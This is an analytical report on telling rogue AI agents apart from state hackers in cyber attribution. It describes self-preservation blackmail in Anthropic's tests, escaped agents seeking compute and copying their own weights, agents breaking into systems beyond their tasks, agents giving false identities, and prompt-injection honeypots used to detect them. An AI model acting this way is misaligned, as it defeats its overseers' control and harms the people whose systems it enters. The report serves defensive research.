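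An exercise at RAND, an American research organisation, suggests how officials might react to an attacker that does not communicate. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which 50 current and former officials and analysts played the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, power and water systems and killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the players did not know who was behind it. All four groups debated who was responsible. China's possible involvement was a central question, and terrorists and a rogue AI were also candidates. The organisers then told the players that uncontrolled AI agents with no known motives had done it. The agents never communicated, and the players wanted to better understand what goals such an AI might have.

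The players had more reason to think of an AI than real officials would. They knew the exercise was about advanced AI, and the first half of the scenario had raised the possibility of shutting down digital systems to contain AI agents. Since the organisers supplied the answer, the exercise can't show whether the players would have found it themselves. The attack was also lethal, which makes it harder to mistake for espionage than a quiet theft of files. The exercise does suggest that even people primed to consider an AI don't treat an attacker's silence as proof of one.

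A demand would not rule out a rogue AI either. An agent that needed money to rent computers could send a ransom note, just as Jadepuffer did. In tests that Anthropic set in a fictional company, almost all the AI models tried to blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. A similar threat to release stolen emails unless a company keeps a certain model running would be far better evidence of a rogue AI than no message. Investigators would still need to check it, since a person could write the same message as a joke or a disguise.

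### NotPetya's sham ransom

States can also fake a criminal motive. The Russian military's NotPetya worm locked victims' files and displayed a demand for $300 in Bitcoin, and many victims at first took it for ransomware. But analysts at the security company Kaspersky found that the identification number on each victim's screen was random. The attackers could not use it to work out a decryption key, so victims who paid could not get their files back.

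The choice of victims also made the disguise less convincing. NotPetya first spread through an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses needed to file their taxes. A criminal would have had little reason to start there with a ransom scheme that could pay out only once or twice before word spread. Russia, which was fighting Ukraine, had a good reason to damage its economy.

Since NotPetya, investigators have known that a ransom demand that can't work may be a cover for state sabotage. A rogue AI could produce such a demand by accident, for example if it encrypted a victim's files and then lost the key when its memory was cleared. The agents at Hugging Face left encryption keys behind and forgot work they had already done, so a mistake like this is easy to imagine. Investigators could reasonably but wrongly take it for a state's deception.

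### What a rogue AI would go after

*When AI Runs the Operations*, published in Just Security, warns that escaped AI agents might attack financial companies and cloud providers to get resources. The article is the researchers' own summary of a March 2026 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The full study describes how agents could keep themselves running if their operators lost control of them, and what they would need to do so.

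The agent would need computing power first, because it can't run without it. It could rent chips on marketplaces that accept cryptocurrency and do few checks on customers, but the institute's researchers consider stealing cloud customers' credentials particularly feasible. They also mention networks of hijacked gaming PCs, as well as universities and national laboratories, which often have large computers and weaker security than companies. An agent might keep stealing new accounts as providers closed the old ones.

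The agent could use money to rent what it could not steal. It could earn some by doing paid work online. Banks open accounts only for people and legal entities, so cryptocurrency would be easier to hold. The study lists theft, fraud and extortion among the illegal ways to get money. Laundering large sums would be the main difficulty, as it is for human thieves.

An agent that runs on its developer's servers would also need a copy of its own model files to survive being switched off. The largest models' files can exceed a terabyte, so moving them takes time and defenders may notice. An agent built on an open-weight model could download the files again without needing to break into an AI company. Investigators would probably attribute a theft of model files to a state. Participants in discussions reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), a science policy organisation, treated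 such theft as a geopolitical risk and not only a company's problem. They also worried that many AI developers' security was closer to that of a university or a start-up.

An agent trying to avoid being shut down could have less obvious targets. The study suggests it might watch the security researchers looking for it, or hide parts of itself in hospitals and other essential services that defenders would hesitate to disconnect. In a hospital or power company, investigators would find hidden, long-lasting access and no theft, which they would also expect from a state that was pre-positioning.

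These are projections about escaped agents. The stray agents of 2026 also took passwords and access keys, but mostly to get something their tasks seemed to require. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and the one that entered Australia's Medicare portal was researching medical spending. The best guide to a stray agent's targets is therefore the job somebody gave it, which an outside investigator does not know.

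Most of the likely targets already have an explanation that involves a state:

| Target | Why a rogue AI might want it | State interest it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Computing power to run on | Spying on the provider's customers |
| Cryptocurrency exchange or bank | Money to rent computers | Revenue, as for North Korea |
| Passwords and access keys | A way into more machines | Preparation for later espionage |
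| AI developer's model files | A copy of itself, or a more capable model | Stealing a strategic technology |
| Chip designer | Flaws in the software that shares out work among chips | Stealing designs that export controls keep out of reach |
| Telephone company's routers | A relay to hide its traffic | Following people's calls and movements, as for Salt Typhoon |
| Power company or hospital | A hiding place that is hard to switch off | Pre-positioning, as for Volt Typhoon |
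| Security company | Learning who is looking for it | Learning which of its own operations are known |
| Obscure records | An answer that its task requires | Usually none |

A government and an AI with quite different aims would both look for computing power, money and access to other people's networks, because these are useful for almost any purpose.

An agent that escaped from an intelligence service would be even harder to recognise. The institute's researchers suggest that it might keep pursuing goals from its original programming, such as damaging a particular country. Its targets would then match the interests of the state that built it, even though nobody there was still directing it. Investigators who blamed that state would have correctly identified the agent's origin but wrongly assumed that the state was ordering the intrusions.

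### A cloud firm and a chip designer

Suppose a cloud provider discovers that an intruder has stolen an administrator's password and studied the system that assigns customers' jobs to AI chips. Three weeks later, a chip designer in the same country finds that somebody has copied the code of its drivers, the programs through which other software uses its chips. The two intrusions used some of the same servers. Neither company has received a demand, and nothing stolen has appeared for sale.

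The investigators would probably set extortion aside fairly quickly. They would notice that several government departments rent machines from the cloud provider, and that export controls keep a rival state from buying the best AI chips. Breaking into the provider would give that state access to official documents, and the driver code might help it build its own chips. Each intrusion makes sense for the rival, and together they look like a campaign to gather intelligence and catch up in AI.

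Now suppose an escaped agent did it. It broke into the cloud provider to find chips it could run on. The provider's controls stopped it from starting its own jobs, so it went to the chip designer to look for a driver flaw that would let it bypass those controls. It wasn't after government documents or chip designs, and it made no demand because it wanted nothing that either company could give it by agreement.

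An AI short of computing power, like a rival state, would be likely to target both the cloud provider and the chip designer. The second intrusion therefore makes an ordinary thief less likely but does little to show whether the rival or an AI is responsible. Investigators who already blamed the rival for the first intrusion would naturally treat the second as confirmation, and become more confident in the rival's guilt without any good reason to prefer that explanation to an AI.

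The investigators would learn more from what the intruder did inside the cloud provider. They would expect a spy to look for the government departments' files, so an intruder that ignored them and repeatedly tried to start jobs on idle chips would fit espionage badly. However, a spy who was caught early might not have reached the files yet. Even if the investigators doubted that it was espionage, they might suspect criminals before an AI, because criminals already break into cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency or to use AI models at somebody else's expense.

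The institute's study contains a fictional scenario much like this one. An experimental hacking agent escapes from American intelligence agencies in 2029. Months later, security researchers notice a new intruder that favours cloud providers. They name it "Cloud Hopper 2.0", after a real Chinese campaign of the 2010s against companies that run other firms' computer systems. Western researchers assume the Chinese military is responsible again, but they reconsider when Chinese researchers report that the intruder is attacking Chinese companies too.

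The story is invented, so it isn't evidence of how analysts would behave, but the clue that undermines the theory makes sense. A Chinese intelligence service has less reason to break into Chinese cloud firms than foreign ones, whereas an agent looking for chips would target them in any country. The clue depends on the rival's companies disclosing the break-ins, and in a crisis, officials on the other side might dismiss their reports as a cover story.

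However, a person may still be in charge when the victims are in many countries. NotPetya damaged Russian companies as well as Ukrainian ones, because the worm spread beyond its targets. *BOSSAI*, by the security company Acronis, describes how one operator used a system of 12 AI agents to target organisations, including Taiwan's emergency services, in 11 countries. With that many agents, one person can target a set of victims that would once have looked too scattered for a single plan.

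### Three obscure archives

Suppose an intruder breaks into a regional water authority and copies river measurements from the 1950s. The next day it enters a university's plant collection database and downloads the records of one orchid species. It then gets past the login page of a small newspaper's archive and reads eleven articles about a dam. It takes nothing else, leaves no hidden access and does not return.

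No intelligence service has an obvious use for any of these files, and no thief could sell them. Together, though, they could show whether the dam wiped out the orchid in that valley. A student or a botanist might want to know that, but hardly anyone would commit three crimes to find out. An AI agent that had a research task and treated each login page as an obstacle to get around would explain both the narrow subject and the excessive methods.

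This pattern helps because the intruder was selective. Victims that merely look random are less useful as clues, because criminals' automated tools attack any site with the right flaw. Some odd victims also make sense once investigators know how the intruder meant to profit. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes a 2026 ransomware operation, run partly by a person and partly by an AI agent, whose victims would puzzle an investigator who assumed the intruder wanted state secrets. The ransom explains why someone would attack a school. In the orchid case, by contrast, the intruder worked hard to get particular files that were useful only to someone answering a particular question.

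Investigators would first have to check whether the intruder had used the archives to reach other targets. State hackers often break into unimportant machines to hide behind them, as George did with Karen's computer in Lin's example. If the water authority's server had passed traffic on to a military base, the river measurements might have been a distraction. An analyst could also suppose that a state was training its hackers on easy targets. Nothing in the archives could disprove that theory, but it would not explain why all three sets of files concerned one valley.

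In practice, such minor thefts may go uninvestigated. Somebody has to compare all three intrusions to see the question behind them, but the victims have no reason to talk to each other. Transluce could match the requests sent to the US Education Department with a published test question because its researchers were looking for AI agents and had the text of the requests.

The clue is also weaker when an agent's task leads it to a place that governments care about. An agent asked to compile the repair history of a retired helicopter might break into a defence ministry's archive to get it. A rival state would choose the same victim, so only the choice of files is odd. The ministry might know within hours that an intruder had been in the archive, but take weeks to establish that it had read only about old helicopters.

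## Tools and techniques that match a known state group

Investigators can compare an intruder's tools and methods with those of known hacking groups before they know what the intruder wanted. A close match can turn a general suspicion of a rival state into an accusation against a particular unit of its intelligence service. A rogue AI may use the same tools as such a unit without belonging to it.

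### What sets one group apart

Talos, the threat research arm of the network company Cisco, looks for similarities in malware, servers, victims and working methods. A group's own malware is usually the best technical clue, because other intruders struggle to get a program its authors keep private. Authors also tend to reuse their code, which is how researchers tied Duqu to Stuxnet. Servers and network addresses can link two intrusions, but an intruder can easily replace them. Many analysts therefore prefer to compare habits, which are harder to change.

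Those habits often don't distinguish one group from another. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2025) looked for techniques and software that only one group had used. Of the 152 groups in the ATT&CK catalogue, 34% had at least one unique technique and 73% had at least one unique piece of software. In Malpedia, a catalogue of 800 groups, only 24% had unique software. Even with the two catalogues combined and the software flaws that each group had exploited included, 64% of the groups had nothing unique to them.

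Intrusions by different groups can look alike, largely because the groups use the same tools. Saha and colleagues found that 46 groups had used Mimikatz, a free program that extracts passwords from Windows computers, and 26 had used Cobalt Strike, a commercial package for security testing. Groups also share some malware privately. Chinese groups reportedly share ShadowPad, so finding it suggests a Chinese group but doesn't show which one.

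Some techniques look unique to one group only because the catalogues are incomplete. For example, ATT&CK linked flooding a network with traffic to a single group, the Russian military's APT28, although the attack is common and other groups have probably used it.

Combinations of techniques are more useful than single ones for telling groups apart. Saha and colleagues compared every pair of groups by dividing the number of techniques that both had used by the number that either had used. The average overlap was only 7%. *To Change Or To Stick* (2024) likewise found that groups had few of their usual combinations of techniques in common.

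But a short list of techniques can easily match the wrong group. The groups TA459 and APT12 each had five techniques listed in ATT&CK. They shared three, or 43% of the seven distinct techniques listed for the two groups. All three were common methods, such as emailing a malicious attachment. If a ministry caught a rogue AI after its first few steps, the ministry's analysts would have a similarly short list.

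A rogue AI's code is unlikely to match a state group's private malware unless the AI has found or stolen a copy. It is more likely to download public tools or write its own, as the agents at Hugging Face did. Analysts who found unfamiliar code would have reason to treat the intruder as a new group. A false match with a known group is therefore more likely to come from public tools, common techniques and servers.

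### One model posing as five state groups

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, June 2026) reported an experiment in which one AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, posed as five state groups: Russia's APT28, APT29 and Sandworm (also called APT44), China's APT41 and North Korea's Lazarus.

For each group, the researchers wrote a long prompt based on the group's ATT&CK page. The prompt assigned the agent the group's identity and described the group's usual goals and favoured techniques, with example commands. Agents on the same network otherwise had the same tools and instructions.

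The first test network imitated a technology company and had about 20 machines. The second came from a military exercise and had about 15 machines, divided between a hospital and a government agency behind separate firewalls. Another AI agent defended the network and had 30 minutes to prepare before the attack. The defender ran on Opus 4.6 in half the experiments and on alias2-mini, a much smaller model, in the other half. The 20 experiments covered every combination of five groups, two networks and two defenders, and each lasted about six hours.

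| Group imitated | Machines taken, company network (Opus / alias2-mini defending) | Machines taken, military network (same order) | Observed techniques found in the group's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT28 | 6 / 12 | 0 / 0 | 32 of 45 (71%) |
| APT29 | 3 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 33 of 41 (80%) |
| APT41 | 4 / 11 | 0 / 0 | 27 of 42 (64%) |
| Sandworm | 2 / 10 | 0 / 2 | 25 of 42 (60%) |
| Lazarus | 8 / 10 | 0 / 0 | 21 of 38 (55%) |

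Balassone and colleagues count all ten attacks on the company network as successes, and say the military network held in all ten experiments, including one stalemate. They define a compromise as control of the system that manages a network's accounts, or of at least three machines, but they apply this slightly unevenly. They counted a compromise when one Sandworm agent took only two machines on the company network. When another took two on the military network, after the defender's session had ended, they counted it as a defence.

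The networks still differ greatly. The agents got in on the company network using default passwords on several systems, but internal barriers on the military network stopped them even after tens of thousands of password guesses.

The percentages in the table come from the company network, where the agents got far enough to use many techniques. Agents posing as different groups started in much the same way, by scanning the network, looking for running services and guessing passwords, and differed only later. On the military network, the agents seldom got past these first steps, so they left little that resembled any particular group.

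In eight of the ten attacks on the company network, the agents also took over Velociraptor, a program the defenders used to manage and investigate their machines, and sent their own commands through it. None of the five profiles suggested this. Balassone and colleagues conclude that individuals can now act like known state groups, which fundamentally undermines attribution by tactics, techniques and procedures.

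### What the match rates leave out

The researchers told the agents whom to imitate, then scored them against the same ATT&CK pages they had used to write the prompts. A high score therefore shows mainly that the model followed its instructions. A rogue AI would normally have no such instructions, and the experiments don't show how closely it might resemble a state group without them, because all 20 gave the agent a profile.

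The paper also doesn't give the match rate against the wrong groups' profiles. An 80% match with APT29 would be good evidence if the same agent's techniques matched only 20% with APT28, but an analyst would learn very little if they matched 75%. The lists in the paper's appendix suggest considerable overlap. At least nine of the techniques the agents used appear on all five groups' lists, including breaking in through an internet-facing application and collecting files from a machine, both of which most capable intruders would do.

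No analysts tried to identify the attacker, and if they had, they would have had more evidence than a list of techniques. Balassone and colleagues acknowledge that the agents did not use custom malware or try to erase their traces. The prompt for APT29 described extremely stealthy operations lasting months or years. Yet in one experiment the defender noticed the APT29 agent after about two hours because it was guessing passwords, which an analyst who knew the real group might well have found odd.

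The paper also makes two claims that are hard to reconcile. According to the abstract, the agents could plausibly be mistaken for the real groups. But according to the discussion, the agents used only 4 to 34% of the relevant techniques in their profiles and bore little resemblance to the groups, because their behaviour was "too generic". The second claim matters more for a rogue AI. If it is right, investigators would struggle to tell one agent from another, but they would not necessarily mistake an agent for APT29.

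Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the attacking agents' software and the alias2-mini model. Another works for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the test networks. Both companies could benefit commercially from evidence that these products can imitate state hackers, although the paper declares no competing interests. The main experiments used only one attacking model and one harness. A preliminary test with another harness produced similar match rates for APT28 and APT29, but two co-authors belong to the group that made it.

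The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that a list of matching techniques is weak evidence on its own, because someone can prompt an agent to use many of a state group's published techniques. The figures from Saha and colleagues support the same conclusion and do not depend on Alias Robotics' products.

### Accidental matches

A rogue AI could resemble a state group without anyone intending it to. Suppose an escaped agent rents the cheapest computers it can find, which happen to be in the rival's capital, and uses them to break into a ministry. Once inside, it uses Mimikatz because the program is free and works well. Investigators trace the traffic to the rival's territory and find a tool that the rival's hackers have often used. They may think the two clues confirm each other, although the agent's choices of computers and tool had nothing to do with the rival.

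The code that an agent leaves behind can also mislead investigators, as when Hugging Face's responders struggled to tell harmless test exercises from rootkits.

The AI model could become a false clue. Investigators who discovered that an intruder used a Chinese open-weight model might suspect China, although anyone can download such a model. The attacker in one 2026 campaign ran the Chinese model DeepSeek in an open-source framework called Hermes Agent. IANS's *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026) reports that the attacker spoke Chinese, was probably a lone individual, and went after 460 targets, mostly in China and neighbouring countries. The Chinese government is unlikely to have sponsored a campaign with so many targets in China.

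The same attacker had set up four other Chinese models and briefly tried American tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*. If the attacker had preferred one of the American tools, investigators who relied on the model's country of origin would have suspected the United States.

Hermes was also one of the platforms that attackers used against Taiwan's government in July, so an analyst who grouped intrusions by framework could have put a lone hacker and a suspected Chinese operation in the same cluster. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks that investigated the DeepSeek campaign, had better evidence because the agent accidentally put its working files online, but most victims would not have such files.

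### Agents that work alike

Different attackers may also start to look alike because their agents make the same decisions. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, argues in *How AI agents could make threat attribution harder* that two unrelated attackers could leave very similar traces if they used the same agent against similar Microsoft networks. The similarity would affect procedures most, which are normally the best part of TTPs for telling groups apart. Kasabji adds that one attacker could look like several if its agent chose a different route through each victim's network.

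The takeovers of Velociraptor seem to offer only limited support for Kasabji's first point, because the agents all ran on the same model and attacked the same network, where the program had a preset password. In every experiment where the defender left such passwords unchanged, the attacker used them. Human intruders might have done the same, but the researchers had no human team for comparison. The result is therefore better evidence that a network's weaknesses shape an intruder's behaviour than that AI agents in general behave alike.

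Convergence could also produce a false match indirectly. Suppose a Chinese intelligence service runs its intrusions on a particular AI model for a year. Analysts notice that the intruder usually takes over the victim's security software first, and they add this habit to the group's profile. Then a rogue agent built on the same model breaks into a defence ministry and does the same. The analysts correctly recognise the behaviour, but it comes from the model, not the Chinese service. This would be another case of the overfitting that Caltagirone and colleagues warned about.

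To avoid this mistake, analysts would need to separate a model's habits from those of the group using it. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, showed in November that this may be possible. They built decoy services that require an intruding agent to provide information before it receives something it is looking for. For example, an agent might have to explain a software change in writing before it receives fake credentials. Models differ in how they word and organise such texts.

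The decoys also revealed differences between harnesses, such as how long each one lets a command run before stopping it. Using only what a defender could observe, Pasquini and colleagues correctly identified the model (out of 15) about 90% of the time and the harness (out of four) 92% of the time. When they told agents to give a false name for their model, the names became unreliable, but the agents' writing still gave useful clues.

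These results are good evidence that some agents can still be told apart, even if they choose similar techniques. However, a ministry would need to place decoys before the intrusion, and the agent would have to use them. The tests also covered a fixed set of models and harnesses, so an unfamiliar model or harness could be harder to recognise. Identifying the software would also not reveal who sponsored it.

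### How Olympic Destroyer framed North Korea

Intruders can also plant clues deliberately. In February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer took down the website of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, so people could not print their tickets, and cut off the wifi for reporters at the opening ceremony. Within days, researchers had found features that they associated with groups from China, Russia and North Korea, according to *Olympic Destroyer (2018)* by CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn.

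Talos examined several of these similarities and found none of them conclusive:

| Suspect | What the malware had in common with it | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lazarus (North Korea) | A similar file name and an unusual way of wiping large files | Published reports had described both, so anyone could copy them |
| APT3 (China) | 18.5% of its code matched a password-stealing tool | The tool was itself based on Mimikatz |
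| APT10 (China) | A function for making encryption keys, previously seen only with this group | The attackers could have copied it |
| Whoever made NotPetya (Russia) | Similar ways of stealing passwords and spreading | Both used Mimikatz code and ordinary Windows features |

On 14 February 2018, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* suggested that the mixture of clues to several groups might itself be a sign of a false flag. The mixture made it harder to blame any one group.

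The most convincing clue pointed to Lazarus. Microsoft's programming tools usually add a hidden record, known as the Rich header, to each program, listing the tools and versions used to build it. The part of Olympic Destroyer that wiped files had exactly the same header as earlier Lazarus malware. SecurityWeek reported that the security company Kaspersky had found this header in no other files in its database.

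Kaspersky says its researchers at first concluded that Lazarus was responsible. But when they investigated an affected site in South Korea, they found the motives and some of the methods did not fit the group, so they checked the header again. Kaspersky's research blog, Securelist, gives a somewhat different account, in which the match seemed too good to be true from the start.

The wiper's header did not match the rest of the program. It listed Visual Studio 6, a set of Microsoft tools from the 1990s, but the program contained start-up code that only the 2010 version produces and referred to a Windows component that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out. Somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus malware. The researchers then found another version of the wiper, uploaded from France on the day of the attack. Its timestamp showed that the attackers had built it after the main attack,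 and its header looked genuine. Securelist's explanation is that the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to add the fake header.

Kaspersky had shown that somebody wanted to frame Lazarus, but not who. In October 2020, more than two and a half years after the attack, American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over it. In a crisis, a government could discover that the evidence against one suspect was false and still have no better suspect by the time it had to respond.

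A rogue AI might plant such clues too, since an escaped agent that wanted to keep running could benefit if its pursuers blamed a foreign government. Kasabji expects agents to make false flags easier to produce consistently and at scale, so investigators might not find a forgotten file next time. But no rogue AI is known to have tried to frame a state. The agents that deceived people in 2026 had narrower aims, such as getting malicious code accepted or fooling an automated scorer.

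Investigators who remember Olympic Destroyer might also suspect planted evidence where there is none. An agent that copies useful code from many public sources might leave fragments that analysts associate with Russian, Chinese and North Korean groups. Since 2018, analysts have had good reason to suspect deception when they see such a mixture, so they might conclude that a skilled intelligence service had arranged the clues, even though the agent had just used whatever code worked.

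### Language models as analysts

Analysts with many intrusions to compare may ask a language model to help. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on 350 reports about known hacking groups. The models correctly identified the group described in a report 87 to 89% of the time, but when given a group's name and description, they got its country wrong in 22 to 30% of cases.

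The researchers also checked whether GPT-4o's confidence matched its accuracy. When the model named a group's country, the two differed by an average of 19 percentage points, and by 38 points when the prompt included worked examples. Mezzi and colleagues describe the models as overconfident, although this measure alone doesn't show whether a model was too confident or not confident enough. A wrong country with a high confidence score would be especially dangerous in a ministry that used the score to decide which answers to check.

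Mezzi and colleagues also call the models inconsistent, but the differences were fairly small. They asked each question ten times, and the range of likely scores was at most two percentage points wide when the models read reports and at most six when they answered from memory. The models date from 2024, and they did not have to solve a new case from raw evidence.

Test scores for newer models are hard to interpret. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on eight collections of security questions, whose tasks include naming the attacker. In two of the collections, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, they found two pairs of similar tasks that ranked the same models quite differently. Agreement between the rankings was 0.29 for one pair and 0.24 for the other, on a scale where 1 means the same order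 and 0 means no relation.

Much of the disagreement arose because the tests differ in whether they give credit for partly correct answers and in how they treat alternative names for the same answer. When Berriche and colleagues scored all eight collections more consistently, nine of the ten models moved by at least three places in at least one ranking. An agency therefore could not treat a model's score on such a test as the chance that the model would be right about the agency's own case.

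More evidence can help a model identify an attacker. Adamov and Carlsson (2025), in *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate*, tested ChatGPT and older machine-learning methods on a real attack on Ukrainian government bodies in January 2022. Investigators had already attributed it to Ember Bear, a group from Unit 29155 of Russia's military intelligence agency. The technical clues overlapped with those of Sandworm, which belongs to another unit of the same agency. The case for Ember Bear became stronger when the researchers gave ChatGPT more intelligence or trained it further. They take this as a sign that AI can solve the attribution problem with the right preparation, but one well-documented case is limited support for that. Mistaking one unit for the other would also have left the blame on Russia.

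These tests don't show how a model would handle an intrusion that no group carried out. All 350 reports in the study by Mezzi and colleagues concerned known groups, and WhisperGate also had a known culprit. A model could do well in such tests by always choosing the most similar group. If a ministry gave such a model the traces of a rogue AI and asked which group was responsible, the answer would be a state whenever the most similar group was a state group.

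## Evidence that could show no government was involved

To clear a rival state of an intrusion, a ministry would have to prove both that an AI carried it out and that nobody directed the AI. The ministry could easily mistake proof that an AI did the hacking for proof that nobody directed it. AI agents did most of the hacking in the GTG-1002 campaign, but people working for a suspected Chinese state group chose the targets. AI agents also hacked Hugging Face, but in that case nobody had told them to.

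The best evidence that nobody ordered a break-in is a record of the task the agent was actually given. Failing to find an order doesn't prove that nobody gave one, but investigators can sometimes find out what the agent was asked to do. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, which explains the intrusion without a government behind it.

### How a decoy tells a model from a person

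Security teams have long used decoy systems called honeypots. These have no legitimate users, so anyone who connects is suspect. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, a Palisade Research paper, Reworr and Volkov (2024) adapted a honeypot to catch AI agents by hiding instructions in the text the server sends to visitors. The login message, for example, included an instruction for language models to run a made-up command, "cat8193", before doing anything else.

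An ordinary hacking script can't act on such a note because it doesn't process English, and a person who reads it has little reason to obey. In one version, the visitor also had to name the first US president, which a script could not do. The server then displayed a request for a poem about the visitor's original purpose, which was meant to get an agent to reveal its instructions.

A curious person might also follow the hidden instruction, so Reworr and Volkov measured response times too. Their test agents usually answered within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. Most scripts were as fast as the agents, so the honeypot still needs the hidden instruction to exclude them.

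In about three months the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempts, of which only eight looked like the work of AI agents. In one of the eight, the visitor followed the hidden instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, so Reworr and Volkov thought the visitor was probably a person. By December 2025, the project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, listed 16,629,593 attempts and 14 possible agents. The 14 had used only seven network addresses, and three had passed both tests.

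These numbers predate the agent campaigns of summer 2026, so they are a poor guide to how common such agents are now. The honeypot also imitated an ordinary server on the open internet, which a group interested in defence ministries might never visit. The timing threshold came from tests with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. A newer model that reasons at length before each step could be slow enough to be mistaken for a person.

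Newer agents also recognise the trick. Pasquini and colleagues planted a published form of hidden instruction that asked agents to state which model they were, and no agent answered truthfully in 30 runs. In the 21 runs where nothing else gave the trap away, every agent identified the text as an attempt to manipulate it, and in 12 it went on to call the machine a decoy. But the agents still sent something to the address in the instruction 27 times, such as an empty message or a false name. No ordinary script would have done that, so a hidden instruction may still expose a language model even when the model gives a false identity.

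### Decoys for agents that nobody controls

In May 2026, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues proposed using honeypots specifically to look for rogue agents, in a report led by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They suggested placing decoys around clusters of AI chips, stores of cloud passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, where an escaped agent would probably look for computing power and money. An AI developer could also plant fake model files on its own network to catch an agent trying to copy itself out.

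A government could afford a honeypot like Palisade's, which Mittelsteadt and colleagues estimate cost about $8,000 to set up and $2,000 a year to run. But a decoy catches only intruders that touch it, and agents can check for signs of one. An operator could also slow an agent's replies to make it look human.

The report also considers how analysts might develop signatures, or recognisable patterns in agents' behaviour. Researchers could run hacking agents in a controlled network and record the traces, collect traces from honeypots and real incidents, or work out what an agent can't do without and look for that. For instance, many agents have to contact a model provider's servers during an attack to find out what to do next, which ordinary malware has no reason to do.

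One of the report's examples of this last pattern is LAMEHUG, malware that got its commands from a language model while running. Ukraine's computer emergency team found it in 2025 and linked it to Russian state hackers. An investigator using a signature based on LAMEHUG would correctly conclude that a language model was involved, but the culprit would still be a state.

A honeypot might also occasionally give evidence of whether a person is directing an agent. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest that pauses at important decisions could mean a person is reviewing the agent's work. An agent might also reveal its system prompt, which contains its operator's standing instructions. Instructions to solve a training exercise would be a good reason to suspect a stray agent. But the operator could have lied in the prompt, as the GTG-1002 operators lied to Claude. In a footnote, Mittelsteadt and colleagues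 describe distinguishing agents under human control from those outside it as an important, unsolved challenge.

### What a model provider's records can show

When an agent runs on a commercial model, the provider's logs contain evidence that a honeypot can't supply. They can connect the agent's actions to a customer's account or to one of the provider's own tests, and they usually include the instructions the agent received. But investigators need a way to find the right log among millions.

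*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for tracing an agent to the account behind it. An authorised body, such as a police force, places distinctive text (for example, an invented reference code like RMA-7T4Q19) where the agent will read it, and notes the time. The body then asks each model provider to search for that text in its logs from within a few minutes of that time. Because the agent sends what it reads to the model, the text should appear in the account's log.

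In their tests, a plain code worked whenever it reached the model intact. An operator who wants to hide can rewrite everything the agent reads before passing it on, which destroys the code. Against such operators, Chocron and colleagues planted combinations of properties that survive rewording, such as the purpose, layout and style of a web page. They then counted a session as a match if it contained at least four of the five properties they had planted. The results for hacking agents were:

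| Condition | Sessions correctly matched |
|---|---|
| Operator changes nothing | 96.4% |
| Operator rewords all incoming text | 92.9% |
| Operator knows the possible properties and rewrites them | 71.4% |

The method also wrongly matched 3.6% of the sessions that contained no planted properties. If a large provider had 10,000 sessions running at the time, about 360 would match wrongly, and investigators would need other evidence to rule them out. The 3.6% figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only 150 sessions.

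A stray agent would be easier to trace than a spy's. Its developer isn't rewriting incoming text to avoid investigators, so a plain code planted in text the agent reads should usually be enough. Investigators may not need to plant one, since Chocron and colleagues note that any passage the agent has read will do if it is long enough and unique within the period searched. A ministry that discovered the intrusion too late to plant a code could use an unusual sentence from a document the intruder had opened. It would have to show that sentence to the provider, which might be a foreign company, and the provider would need to still have the logs. Spies' intrusions often go unnoticed for months, and providers may have deleted their records by then.

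Finding the account doesn't establish who gave the order. Chocron and colleagues treat the account holder as the responsible operator, even if the holder is a company whose agent went wrong by accident. Investigators would have to read the agent's instructions and find out who wrote them. If an engineer had started a test on a closed network and the agent had left the network, the log would show the assigned task, when the agent departed from that task, and no later message from a person telling it to continue.

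Other logs would be harder to interpret. Suppose a customer had asked for the repair history of a retired military helicopter and added "use whatever means you need". An aviation enthusiast might write that without imagining a break-in, but an intelligence officer who wanted a break-in might write the same thing to avoid asking for one directly. The customer's identity and earlier requests would be more useful than the wording.

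### Payments and rented computers

The cloud company hosting an agent also has records of who opened the account, how they paid and where they logged in from. Payment from an intelligence service's front company would be strong evidence of a government sponsor. If the agent was running on an AI developer's ordinary research account, it is much more likely to be a rogue agent.

An escaped agent might pay for servers with cryptocurrency it had stolen. Investigators who followed the money would find a theft and no employer, but this would not rule out a government, because North Korea's hackers also steal cryptocurrency and rent servers. The trail would be evidence of a rogue AI only if most of the stolen money went to computing power for the agent and none of it reached a person.

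The rented machine may be more informative than the payment. If police seize it in time, they might find the model, its instructions and its notes on its next steps. If no provider was hosting the model, these files may be the only surviving record of what the agent did. Months of activity without any human login would be consistent with an escape, but an intelligence service could also start an agent and leave it alone. Investigators would need to trace the agent back to its first machine and find out who, if anyone, put it there.

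Chocron and colleagues write that investigators can already solve individual cases by combining platform records, financial trails and court orders, but that each case needs its own investigation across several organisations. This is a reasonable way to solve a crime, but it is slow, and a government in a crisis may have only days.

### Intercepted conversations and admissions

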